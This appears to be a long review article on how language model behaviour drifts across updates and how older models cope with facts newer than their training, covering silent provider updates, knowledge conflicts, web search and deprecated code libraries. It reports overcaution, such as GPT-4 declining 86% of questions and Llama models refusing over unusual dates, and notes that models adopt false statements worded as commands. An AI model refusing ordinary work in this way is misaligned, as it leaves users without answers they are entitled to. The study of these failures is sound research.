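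The rubric roughly doubled the regressions in the Gemini update and roughly halved them in the GPT update. Yu and colleagues suggest that a rubric has many steps, so a small change in the model at one of them can alter the final grade. When an update greatly changes a model's direct judgements, explicit rules may limit the change, though Yu and colleagues did not test this. An operator who writes a detailed definition to keep a term stable should therefore check it again after each update.

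Some of the regressions seem to come from a change in where the model sets the boundaries between grades. Under the direct instructions, exact matches with the human grades fell from 58% with Qwen2.5 to 43% with Qwen3 on one dataset, and from 59% to 49% on the other. Correlation with the human grades rose slightly on the first dataset and clearly on the second, as one would expect if Qwen3 ordered the passages at least as well but used different boundaries.

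Under the direct instructions, Llama 3 was right and Llama 3.1 wrong on 6.7% of passages, and the reverse was true on 21.8%. The two versions therefore graded at least 28.5% of the passages differently.

To find the causes of regressions, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash versions. With the rubric, it attributed 33.3% of regressions to an overly strict threshold for relevance, which is a change in how the model applies the term. In another 18.3%, the newer version's reasoning was sound but its final score contradicted it, so these cases should not be counted as a new understanding of "relevant." Yu and colleagues see them as evidence that the rubric's many steps make it fragile. They checked only 50 of the classifications by hand, and the model that made them was one of the versions under study.

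### A changed model behind an unchanged name

An operator can prepare for an announced update, but a provider can also change what users get under a model's name without announcing it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the model stays the same but its delivery changes, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model offered under that name.

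Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that a provider can alter a system's behaviour without changing the weights, by changing its standing instructions, its safety classifiers or the routing of requests. All nine providers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could pin to a fixed version. Two published a central list showing which version each general name stood for. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it to newer models. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in its safety documents.

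Even a dated name doesn't settle what happened when results change. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o to judge answers written in different styles, such as step-by-step or by analogy. A program gave more weight to styles that won. Liu measured how much practice on text tasks changed the weights that the program later reached on visual tasks:

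γ = ‖w(text, then visual) − w(visual only)‖ ÷ ‖w(visual only)‖,

where w is the list of style weights. In May 2026, γ averaged 1.176 over eight runs. In June, with the same dated version of GPT-4o, it was exactly 0 in all eight.

Exact zeros in every run suggest that the program never received a usable verdict, perhaps because calls failed or it couldn't read the replies. The program picks styles at random, so even random verdicts from the evaluator would leave different weights from run to run. Liu instead calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. Both batches reached GPT-4o through a proxy, an intermediary service. When Liu used a different service on 27 June, with the same dated version, the effect returned, at 1.254 over five runs.

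If OpenAI changed the model, it must have reversed the change by then, or the change must have affected only one service. A fault in the proxy or Liu's software seems more likely. Also, the experiment measured a preference for answering styles, not the use of a term.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports that one component of Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias in yes-or-no answers roughly halved over seven weeks while another held steady, although the model's name stayed the same. Because only part of the behaviour moved, the change might not have shown in a single overall score.

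Random variation in a model's answers can also look like the effect of an update. Huang sent three models the same prompts again after days or weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its answer 98.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%, even though Luna's average position on the questions had barely moved. An operator who compared single answers from Luna would see about one in seven change without any detectable drift.

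Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suggest a silent change to the provider's infrastructure, but they ran each prompt only three to five times. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in ten of the model's functions fails, with no change over time. The chance of five successes one day and at least one failure in five the next is

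0.9⁵ × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.24.

Silent faults do happen, though. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on three bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

### Judgement, format and refusal

A score can change even when the model's judgement hasn't. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between its March and June 2023 versions. The newer version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running, so the drop is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

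Refusals can also be mistaken for a change in how a model uses a term. In tests by Chishti and colleagues, some Claude versions returned empty data on security grounds where an older version had supplied the data. If software counts an empty reply as "not high-risk", a stricter refusal policy will make the model seem to apply "high-risk" to fewer cases.

Huang shows how to separate some of these effects. If a model says yes to "Do you approve?", it should say no to "Do you oppose?". When its answers don't match in this way, it may be favouring a word, such as "no", or a position, such as the last option printed. Huang therefore measured the mismatch d twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" first:

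- word effect = ½ (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first)
- position effect = ½ (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first)

On a scale from −1 to 1, the mismatch for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was −0.91 with "yes" first and works out to −0.49 with "no" first. The word effect was therefore −0.70, a strong pull towards "no", and the position effect was −0.21, a pull towards the last option.

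The wording of a question affects a model's verdict most in borderline cases. Huang models the probability of a given verdict as σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Here θ is the model's leaning on the case, m is the effect of the wording, and s is how gradually the model's answers change between the two verdicts. With illustrative values of m = 0.2 and s = 0.25, rewording the question moves the probability from 31% to 69% when θ = 0, but only from 92% to 98% when θ = 0.8. Borderline cases are also where two policies for "harmful" disagree, so evaluators could easily mistake the effect of rewording a test for a change in the boundary.

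Letting the model state its decision in its own words largely avoids this problem. Huang had two other models classify such free-text decisions, and they agreed on 99.3% of them. All the questions were moral dilemmas, so the method still needs testing on terms such as "high-risk". An operator could try it by giving both versions the same borderline cases several times, recording refusals and unreadable replies separately, and comparing only the remaining decisions.

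## What does an older model do with facts newer than its training?

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, rejected the premise of his question and suggested he had seen misinformation. According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google did not make this mistake.

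That version of ChatGPT had training data up to September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), so its weights held nothing about the raid. But it could have searched the web, where news sites had already reported the raid. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. They blamed the earlier error on inconsistent decisions about when to search, not stale data. Both contributed, though, because the old weights supplied the wrong answer and the missing search left it uncorrected. Marcus got a correct answer within a couple of hours and thought OpenAI had already patched the problem, so the later successes are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would have handled the next unexpected event.

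In the earlier example of the head of procurement, one line of context was enough to redirect a message to the right person. Without a human to supply that line, a model must detect that something may have changed, look it up, accept what it finds, revise whatever depends on it, and act on the result. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same outdated answer, but the remedies differ. The experiments below again test one model at a time.

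### Noticing that something may have changed

Barrett's question named the event, which gave the chatbots a reason to check. Many requests don't mention what has changed. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested eight models on such requests. From Wikidata they collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, after every model's stated cut-off.

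They then had a language model write two kinds of question about each event. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, for example, died on 5 March 2026. The direct question asks whether he is alive. The indirect question asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for an anthology on programming languages, without mentioning him. The researchers kept an indirect question for a given model only if that model recommended the person in all three of its answers with search off. With search on, an answer counted as correct if it did not recommend that person.

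The models did much worse on the indirect requests than on the direct ones when they used their providers' own search tools. For deaths, the median gap was 40.5 percentage points when the models used little reasoning and 27.5 points when they used a lot. For departures from office, it was 18.7 and 15.0 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check who holds an office more readily because office-holders change routinely.

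The researchers also gave every model the same search tool, which let them record each query. These are the results on deaths for five of the models:

| Model | Direct questions, high effort | Indirect requests, low effort | Indirect requests, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 35.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% |
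| GLM-5.1 | 100.0% | 66.5% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

Each row uses requests chosen for that model, so the rows are only roughly comparable. On a common set of requests, GPT-5.4's figure still rose from 26.0% to 90.5% with more reasoning, while Kimi K2.6's barely changed.

Most of the failures on deaths happened because the model never checked. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, at least three quarters of these failures occurred when the model either didn't search or searched only about other parts of the request. Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 68% of the requests at low effort. When it made at least two searches, it got 79% right, close to the other models. It may have searched more often where the need was more obvious, so forcing it to search every time might not raise its accuracy on the remaining requests to that level.

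The models' instructions stated the date and their own training cut-off, and told them to search before answering anything that might be time-sensitive, but they evidently did not treat a request for a foreword as time-sensitive.

These figures don't show how often ordinary users get outdated recommendations, because the researchers selected requests on which each model reliably named the wrong person. The scores may also overstate how well the models use the new fact, because an answer that leaves out Hoare but recommends another scientist who has died counts as correct. A model may also leave out Hoare because its search returned other names, without finding that he had died. With its own search tool and little reasoning, Qwen3.7-Max reported the death in 21% of the direct questions but left the person out of 30% of its recommendations.

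More reasoning is the remedy with the best evidence. In cases involving deaths, raising reasoning effort from low to high reduced failures from missing or unrelated searches by an average of 28.9 points, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points. Phukan and colleagues expect that telling a model to verify the facts behind its answer would also help, but they did not test this. It could require many checks, because an answer can depend on unstated assumptions, such as that a recommended speaker is alive. The model would have to list these assumptions, check each one for every candidate, and check the replacements for any candidate it rejects.

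They therefore suggest that a model should weigh how likely an assumption is to be out of date against how much the answer depends on it. A simple version of this rule is to check whenever

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the fact has changed, L is the loss from relying on it if it has, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose, hypothetically, that an elderly candidate has a 5% chance of having died since the cut-off, and that inviting a dead man is a hundred times as costly as a search. Then p × L is five times c, and the model should check even though the candidate is very probably alive.

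### Predicting how long a fact will last

To apply such a rule, a model needs an estimate of p. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, proposed getting one by predicting how long a fact is likely to stay true, a task they called fact duration prediction. They trained small language models on facts with known durations, such as how long someone played for a team, and used the predictions to lower a question-answering system's confidence in its older answers:

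adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(duration ≥ m),

where m is the time since the system's training data ended. If a system is 90% confident in a coach's name, its data are three years old, and coaches in that post have a 30% chance of lasting three years or more, its adjusted confidence is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%.

Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions from real web searches, 157 of which had answers that changed between 2018 and 2021. A system trained on the 2018 answers scored 36.0% against those answers and 17.4% against the 2021 ones. Adjusting the system's confidence roughly halved the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.131, but could not supply the new answers.

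They also had the system search an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia only when the prediction gave at least a 50% chance that the fact had changed. It searched for 45.7% of the questions and got 20.5% of all questions right, whereas a system that always searched got 19.6%. The difference is about three questions, so selective searching did about as well as constant searching, but the result probably doesn't show that it did better.

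The method doesn't account for when a fact became true. Suppose a mayor with a fixed four-year term took office three years before the training data ended, so she leaves one year after they end. When the data are three years old, she has been gone for two years, but the model would stay confident in her name because the method only compares the four-year term with the age of the data. Another limit, which Phukan and colleagues point out, is that a model that checks only facts that change often will miss a death, which is rare but invalidates every recommendation of that person.

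Some changes are hard to anticipate from the answer. Phukan and colleagues imagine a user who asks where to go on safari. A drought has driven the animals away from a famous reserve, which remains open. A model that checks its assumptions would confirm that the reserve is open and recommend it. Someone who had heard about the drought would easily infer that sightings would be poor, but few people would think of droughts when checking a travel recommendation. For such cases, Phukan and colleagues favour updating the model's weights so that it has some idea of what might have changed, even if it has to search for the details.

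### Looking it up

Whether a chatbot searches depends partly on its provider's systems. CJR explains that searches are slow and expensive, so providers use automated systems to decide which questions need one, and don't disclose how these work. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud", which led it to devote fewer computing resources to the answer. An operator who builds an agent can reduce this uncertainty by requiring a search for certain tasks, such as looking up who currently holds a post before messaging them.

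A model can usually find a widely reported change easily once it has the right question. With high reasoning effort, nearly all combinations of model and search tool in BlindToChange answered at least 96.5% of direct questions about deaths correctly. Local changes are probably harder to find. Newspapers are unlikely to report that a company has a new head of procurement, so an agent may have to search the company's own records.

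The wording of the query also matters. Some models searched for a person's recent public appearances instead of whether the person was alive or still in office. Because the changes were recent, these searches often returned news from before them, which made the old fact look current. Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026, and an April search for her recent statements as mayor could easily have returned several from her final weeks in office. Searching for the current mayor of Paris would have checked directly whether she still held the post.

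A search may return outdated documents alongside current ones, because few web pages receive regular updates. Zhang and Choi simulated this by running their system on two copies of Wikipedia, from 2018 and 2021. The system discounted each answer by the age of the copy it came from. It used the newer copy for 45% of the questions and scored 19.3%, almost the same as with the newer copy alone. Discounting by age could therefore help where no single source is both complete and current, although the test's 322 questions are too few to detect a small drop in score.

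A current source can help very little. In the same experiment, replacing the 2018 copy of Wikipedia with the 2021 copy raised the accuracy of an otherwise unchanged system only from 17.1% to 19.6%. That system is several generations old, and the result doesn't show whether it failed to find the right passage or found it and still gave the old answer.

### Believing what the context says

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between the information in a model's weights and the information in its context. For example, an older model has one when it associates "Corvane" with parcels from its training and a message describes Corvane as an insurer.

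*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how five models handle such conflicts. It paired each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with a false statement, such as the wrong name for a film's director. In one condition, the model saw the false statement before the question. In another, it answered the question first and then received the statement, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In a smaller test with 100 of the questions, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of cases in which each model adopted the false answer.

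| Model | Statement shown first | After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | After the model's own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

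When the statement came first, the models accepted it almost every time, which is encouraging for updating older models through their context. They accepted it less often once they had given an answer of their own. (DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect hedging, since a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer.) The second condition also adds the model's own answer to the context, so the two conditions differ in content as well as order, and the result is not path-dependence in Page's strict sense. It still suggests that operators should put known updates at the start of the context, because an agent that has already written "Corvane, the courier" in a thread may be harder to correct.

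The models were more resistant to false statements about familiar subjects, with Gemini a partial exception. Jeripity Venkata measured familiarity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For Claude, the fitted slope was −0.391 per unit of the natural logarithm of page views, so a tenfold increase in views cuts the odds that Claude accepts the false statement by about 60% (e^(−0.391 × 2.303) ≈ 0.41). If models resist true updates in the same way, an older model would accept a new fact about an obscure supplier more readily than one about a famous company.

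How often a fact changes seems to matter too. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes her research group's tests on facts that never change, change over time or are disputed. Contradictory context changed the models' answers most for facts that never change and least for facts that change often, which is the reverse of what an outdated model needs. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found none, but most of the questions in that test concerned fixed facts, such as who directed a film, so the two results don't conflict.

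Tests with made-up contradictions can exaggerate how often models resist the context they are given. Augenstein's group found less resistance when models were given real documents retrieved for fact-checking. The models used documents more when the language was direct and assertive, and used long documents less faithfully.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, examined wording in more detail. They took 3,462 facts, replaced the correct answer in each with a false one, and expressed the result in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 statements. A model counted as persuaded only if it both accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Averaged over 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion weights, some forms persuaded reliably better than others:

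- **More persuasive:** commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to an authority, and the tone people use with small children.
- **Less persuasive:** hedged claims ("might be"), reports of what somebody else believes, and counterfactual statements.

Larger models followed the context less than smaller ones, and fine-tuned models less than base models.

These preferences could cause problems between agents. Suppose a newer agent has good but incomplete evidence that an insurer now uses the name Corvane. If it writes "Corvane might now be an insurer", an older agent may ignore it, but may believe a careless agent that writes "Remember that Corvane is an insurer". But Du and colleagues tested only false claims, and on models smaller than most that run agents. A direct statement with its source and date, such as "According to the company register of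 1 September, Corvane is an insurer", would at least appeal to authority and give the older agent something to check.

### When a model is right to resist

A model that believed everything in its context would be easy to update and just as easy to deceive. How far it should believe a claim depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how reliable the source is. By Bayes' theorem,

P(claim is true, given the report) = p·h ÷ (p·h + (1 − p)·f),

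where p is the probability of the claim before the report, h is the chance that the source would make the claim if it were true, and f is the chance that it would make the claim if it were false.

Suppose a source with h = 0.9 and f = 0.01 names a new chief executive for a company, and the prior probability that this person had taken over since the model's cut-off was 20%. The report raises that probability to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.008), or about 96%. If the same source reports that London is now the capital of France, and the prior probability is one in 100,000, the result is still below 0.1%. A model should therefore accept the first report and reject the second, although both contradict its weights.

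The capture of a sitting president is also improbable on any given day, and a single user's question is weak evidence for it, so ChatGPT had some reason to doubt Barrett. But it was wrong to deny the event without searching, which would have provided more evidence. Each independent report with the same h and f would multiply the odds by 90. If the prior probability were one in 10,000, one report would raise the odds to only about 1 to 111, but three would raise them to about 73 to 1. News reports often copy one another, so three articles may provide less evidence than that. Perplexity's answer gave late 2025 as the date of its information, but still described reports of the capture as probably coming from misinformation.

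Telling a model which source to trust does not solve this problem. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the false statement every time. Claude and GPT-5.5 rejected it more than 90% of the time when given the opposite instruction. Rejection was always better in this experiment because every statement was false, but an outdated model given the same instruction would presumably reject true updates too. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge. That may protect against false statements about films, but a model's knowledge of who now runs a company may be out of date. A better instruction would tell the model to check a current, independent source.

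### Revising what depends on the new fact

A model that accepts a new fact may still fail to revise what follows from it, as Cohen and colleagues found with edited models. The same can happen when a model reads the fact in its context. An older agent might read that Corvane is now an insurer and still withhold a premium until a parcel arrives.

Feng and Chen (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested models on TRACK, a set of problems that require several steps of reasoning from facts that contradict what a model learned in training. Giving a model the updated facts could make its answers worse than giving it none, and the effect grew with the number of updated facts. Feng and Chen found that this happened because models sometimes failed to take up the new facts faithfully and sometimes reasoned badly even when they had.

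A model has more chances to miss an update when a problem contains more of them, which partly explains why the drop in performance grows with the number of facts. If a model took up each update with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would use all of them in 81% of problems with two updates, but in only 53% of problems with six. This does not explain why a model would do worse with updates than without them. One possible reason is that a model that takes up only half of the updates combines premises that were never true at the same time, while a model without updates reasons from old facts that are at least consistent with each other.

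Research on fine-tuning and model editing suggests putting new facts in the context, and that advice still holds for a single fact and a simple question. For longer tasks, TRACK gives operators a reason to supply only the updates that bear on the task, and perhaps to spell out their consequences. "Corvane is an insurer, so do not wait for a delivery note before paying" leaves the older agent with less to infer than "Corvane is an insurer". It is not yet known whether spelling out consequences helps on problems like those in TRACK.

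### Acting when the date may be wrong or the facts may be old

A model that detects that its information may be out of date can answer anyway, answer with a warning, ask someone or decline. Pęzik and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often they decline.

Declining too often makes a model less useful. When Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 their questions in 2023, it declined to answer 86% of them. It declined 95% of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. They concluded that it was too cautious. Some of the unchanged answers may have changed between 2021 and the test, so GPT-4's caution was perhaps less excessive than it seems. Still, it distinguished poorly between facts that change quickly and facts that last.

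A model needs to know today's date to judge how old its knowledge is. Many models receive it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before the user's message. For some models, software fills in the date automatically, so the prompt changes every day. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined how this affects tasks whose answers don't depend on the date, such as school maths, exam questions and short programs. They ran six open models with 3 to 24 billion weights on four benchmarks, changing only the date.

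Changing the date from one day in 2024–2026 to another switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. These switches largely cancelled out, so the overall score moved by a median of only 2.3 points. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions the computer processed at once.

The researchers found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, compared with the original date, at any date they scored within 2024–2026. They then searched for the most disruptive dates from year 0 to 9999. Only the two Llama models showed significant losses, all at dates far outside 2024–2026. Llama 3.2 3B lost 20.8 points on an instruction-following test with a date in 1963, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on exam questions with one in 3846.

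These losses came mostly from refusals. Llama's system prompt gives a knowledge cut-off of December 2023, with the date directly below it. When the date was absurd, the models often questioned it instead of answering. For Llama 3.2 3B, refusals made up 61% of the answers that went from right to wrong on two of the benchmarks. Moving the stated cut-off to before 1941 and 1963 removed most of the loss.

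Refusals because the date precedes the model's own training, which would be somewhat reasonable, don't fully explain the loss. Moving the stated cut-off to the year 3000, which left both dates before it, also removed 40% to 61% of the loss. When the researchers fixed the day at 14 July and varied only the year, Llama 3.1 8B lost no more than 5.2 points on exam questions or maths for any year. The larger losses depended on particular combinations of day, month and year, which suggests they came more from a quirk in how the models process certain strings than from a judgement about time.

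Operators therefore have little reason to hide the true date from an older agent, which needs it to estimate what may have changed. Evaluators have more reason to fix the date, but Zahran and colleagues found that none of eleven widely used evaluation packages does so by default. If the 4.3% figure carried over to yes-or-no verdicts on a term, two copies of one frozen model run on consecutive days would contradict each other often enough to account for most of the 5% disagreement that Schoenegger and colleagues allowed a pair. An evaluator who tests an older model on Monday and a newer one on Tuesday could then mistake part of that variation for a difference between generations, unless both models receive the same date.

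## How does outdated knowledge affect software agents?

Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. A function's name is a shared term because everyone who writes or reads the code must use it for the same operation. In new releases, maintainers sometimes rename a function, change its arguments (the inputs it accepts) or deprecate it, which means they advise against using it and may later remove it. A coding agent that learned the old usage will tend to keep writing it.

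Software gives unusually clear evidence about outdated terms. Each release defines what a name does, so anyone can install that release and run the agent's code to see whether the agent was right, which isn't possible for a term like "high-risk".

The right usage also depends on which version of a library a project requires. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 files in which public projects list the libraries they need. Many projects required releases much older than the latest one, and an agent that uses the newest function in such a project also makes a mistake. Like most of the evidence so far, the studies below test one model or agent at a time.

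### One changed argument

Seaborn is a Python library for drawing charts. One of its charts, the violin plot, uses a smooth outline to show how values are distributed, and a number called the bandwidth controls the smoothing. Programmers used to set the bandwidth with an argument named `bw`. From release 0.13.0 they should use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead.

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked GPT-4o mini for a violin plot with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5, and told it to use release 0.13.0. The model wrote:

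```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
```

The researchers' test rejected this line, with a message that `bw` should not be used and that the two newer arguments should replace it. A corrected version is:

```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

The message came from the test, not from seaborn. Libraries often keep accepting a deprecated argument for several releases and only print a warning. So without the test, the model's line might have produced a chart, and the user might not have noticed the problem until a later release dropped the argument.

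### How often models get it wrong

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early study by Wang and colleagues found models using deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. The early study looked specifically at functions with a known replacement, so these rates don't apply to generated code as a whole. The models included GPT-3.5, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

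Misra and colleagues tested models on whole programs, using 328 problems they wrote by hand from documented changes in 26 libraries between 2014 and 2023. Each problem names the required release, and the researchers ran every answer with that release installed. The strongest models, from 2024 and 2025, solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Most had probably seen the right usage, because the researchers chose releases from within the models' training periods.

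Not every failure came from confusing one release with another. One problem required computing the logarithm of a normal probability in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used functions that exist in the required release, but its method breaks down for large negative inputs, an ordinary numerical mistake. Misra and colleagues had no matching set of problems about functions that never changed, so their results don't show how much of the failure rate comes from changes between releases.

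Ashik and colleagues studied changes that the models could hardly have learned. They collected 270 changes that eight Python libraries published after December 2023, and tested 11 models whose training data ended before then. Each model received a description of the change and had to write a short program that used it. This created a knowledge conflict between the function the model had learned and the one in its context. Adding up the study's counts for all 2,970 programs gives these results:

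| What the model received | Programs that took up the change and ran |
|---|---|
| A short description of the change | 34% |
| The description and the function's documentation | 58% |
| The same, with instructions to reason step by step and check the code | 67% |

Ashik and colleagues report the share of programs that ran, counting only those that had at least partly adopted the change. The average was 43% with the description, 66% with documentation and about 74% with the added instructions.

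The models had more trouble writing working code with the new information than accepting it. In the best condition, they ignored the change in 195 programs, but in another 781 they adopted it and wrote code that did not run. About half of those 781 programs had errors unrelated to the change, such as faulty syntax, and about a quarter used the new function with the wrong arguments. The models had to apply what they had read, whereas in the tests with false statements about films, a model that believed the statement only had to repeat it.

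The models sometimes misread a new name as ordinary words. In 2024 the library NumPy introduced the function `unique_values`. Although GPT-4o mini had the documentation in its context, it called the older function `unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

All but one of the models were open models with at most 34 billion weights, and today's models would probably do better. On the other hand, the researchers counted a program as a success if it ran, even if it computed the wrong thing.

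### Many releases in one set of weights

LibEvoBench covers a different situation, in which a model has trained on code written for many releases. Cipollone and colleagues installed 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, a library for scientific computing. They compared each release with its official documentation to record which functions it contained and which arguments those functions accepted. They then separated functions that had stayed the same throughout from those that maintainers had added, removed or altered.

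One study tested 13 models on about 124,000 items of three kinds. A model had to fill in a missing call in real code from a project that required a known release, name a function from a description that omitted its name, or list from memory the arguments a function takes in a given release. In the main tests, the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Score on unchanged functions | Score on changed functions | Combined score |
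|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 67.9 |

For each library and task, the combined score is

average of 2SE ÷ (S + E) − ½ × (spread of E across releases) − ½ × A,

where S and E are the scores on unchanged and changed functions in one release, and A is the rate of answers that belong to a different release. The first term is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't make up for poor results on changed functions by doing well on the rest. GPT-5.4 comes out ahead of GPT-5.5 mainly because its results vary less from release to release.

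The gap between the two kinds of function widens towards the newest releases. In PyTorch, it grew from 5.6 to 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 7.5 to 24.8 points for GPT-5.1. Step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-5.1's scores, but the gap still grew from 5.2 to 21.7 points. Larger versions of Qwen3.5 scored higher than smaller ones but declined at almost the same rate.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse on changed functions, and increasingly so for newer releases, even though their training data end after the newest release in the benchmark. Cipollone and colleagues think the decline depends on how much code for each release had accumulated by the time of training. Similarly, models defined newly coined Korean words poorly for years after the words appeared.

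### Missing knowledge or mixed-up versions?

When models filled in missing function calls, a description of the function raised their accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the required release brought no measurable improvement. Even with reasoning switched on, adding the release raised accuracy by only 1.7 to 2.8 points for changed PyTorch functions in the three models tested this way. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are largely unable to use the release number, because training mixes code from all releases without tracking which release each usage belongs to.

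The results for arguments support this explanation best. For PyTorch functions whose arguments had changed between releases, GPT-5.5 was asked to list the arguments in a named release. Of the arguments it listed, 6.3% belonged to the same function in another release, and 6.5% belonged to none of the releases studied. About half of its errors therefore came from applying accurate information about the function to the wrong release. Across all models and libraries, about 4% to 14% of the arguments given belonged to another release. This error was much rarer when the models wrote calls inside real code, where they could leave out uncertain arguments.

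Naming a release brought no improvement, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The release number affects which function name is right only if the operation's name has changed between releases. At most 2.5% of the names that models gave for changed functions belonged to another release, so naming the release could correct few errors. Most wrong names belonged to other functions in the same release or were invented. Limited training data on newer functions could explain many of these errors without any confusion between releases, and Cipollone and colleagues treat such confusion as secondary to the general loss of accuracy.

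An agent may call a function with outdated arguments because its model never learned the new ones, or because the model knows both sets but not which release each belongs to. Both problems probably contribute. To separate them, one could ask a model about functions whose arguments changed between two releases and count how often its answers change accordingly. A model that gives the old arguments both times may never have learned the new ones. If it can produce both sets but matches them to the wrong releases, more training text of the same kind might not help, because the model lacks only the link between arguments and release.

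An agent may also have no reason to suspect a mistake. Models often fall back on familiar functions that still exist in the required release, so the code runs and nothing prompts a search. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch items, it never used the tool, even though every item named the release.

### Documentation, tests and search

Supplying documentation is cheap and helps consistently, but the gains are limited. Misra and colleagues added an automatic search of a documentation collection, which raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 58.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 56.1%. On average, the search found only about half of the relevant documents, so better retrieval might help further. An operator pays for the retrieval and a longer context, and has to make sure the documentation matches the installed release.

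Running the code helped more. When GPT-4.1 received the error message from a failed test and could try again, its success rate rose from 48.5% to 63.4%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 48.8% to 65.9%. Some of this gain may come from error messages that contain the answer, as the one about `bw` does. The method also requires somebody to write a suitable test.

Web search alone helped little in the same benchmark. GPT-4o solved 49% of the problems when it answered directly. As an agent that could search the web but not run code, it solved 24% to 34%, depending on the search service. Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well either way. The agents ran on different software from the direct tests, which may explain GPT-4o's drop. Agents that could also run code did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and search service.

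One failure shows how a search can leave an agent no better off. A coding assistant called Zencoder had to compute the modified Bessel function I₀ with PyTorch 1.10, which provides it as `torch.special.i0`. The assistant searched the web three times, found no clear confirmation that the function existed in that release, and wrote its own version. For inputs of 15 or more it used the approximation

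I₀(x) ≈ eˣ ÷ √(2πx),

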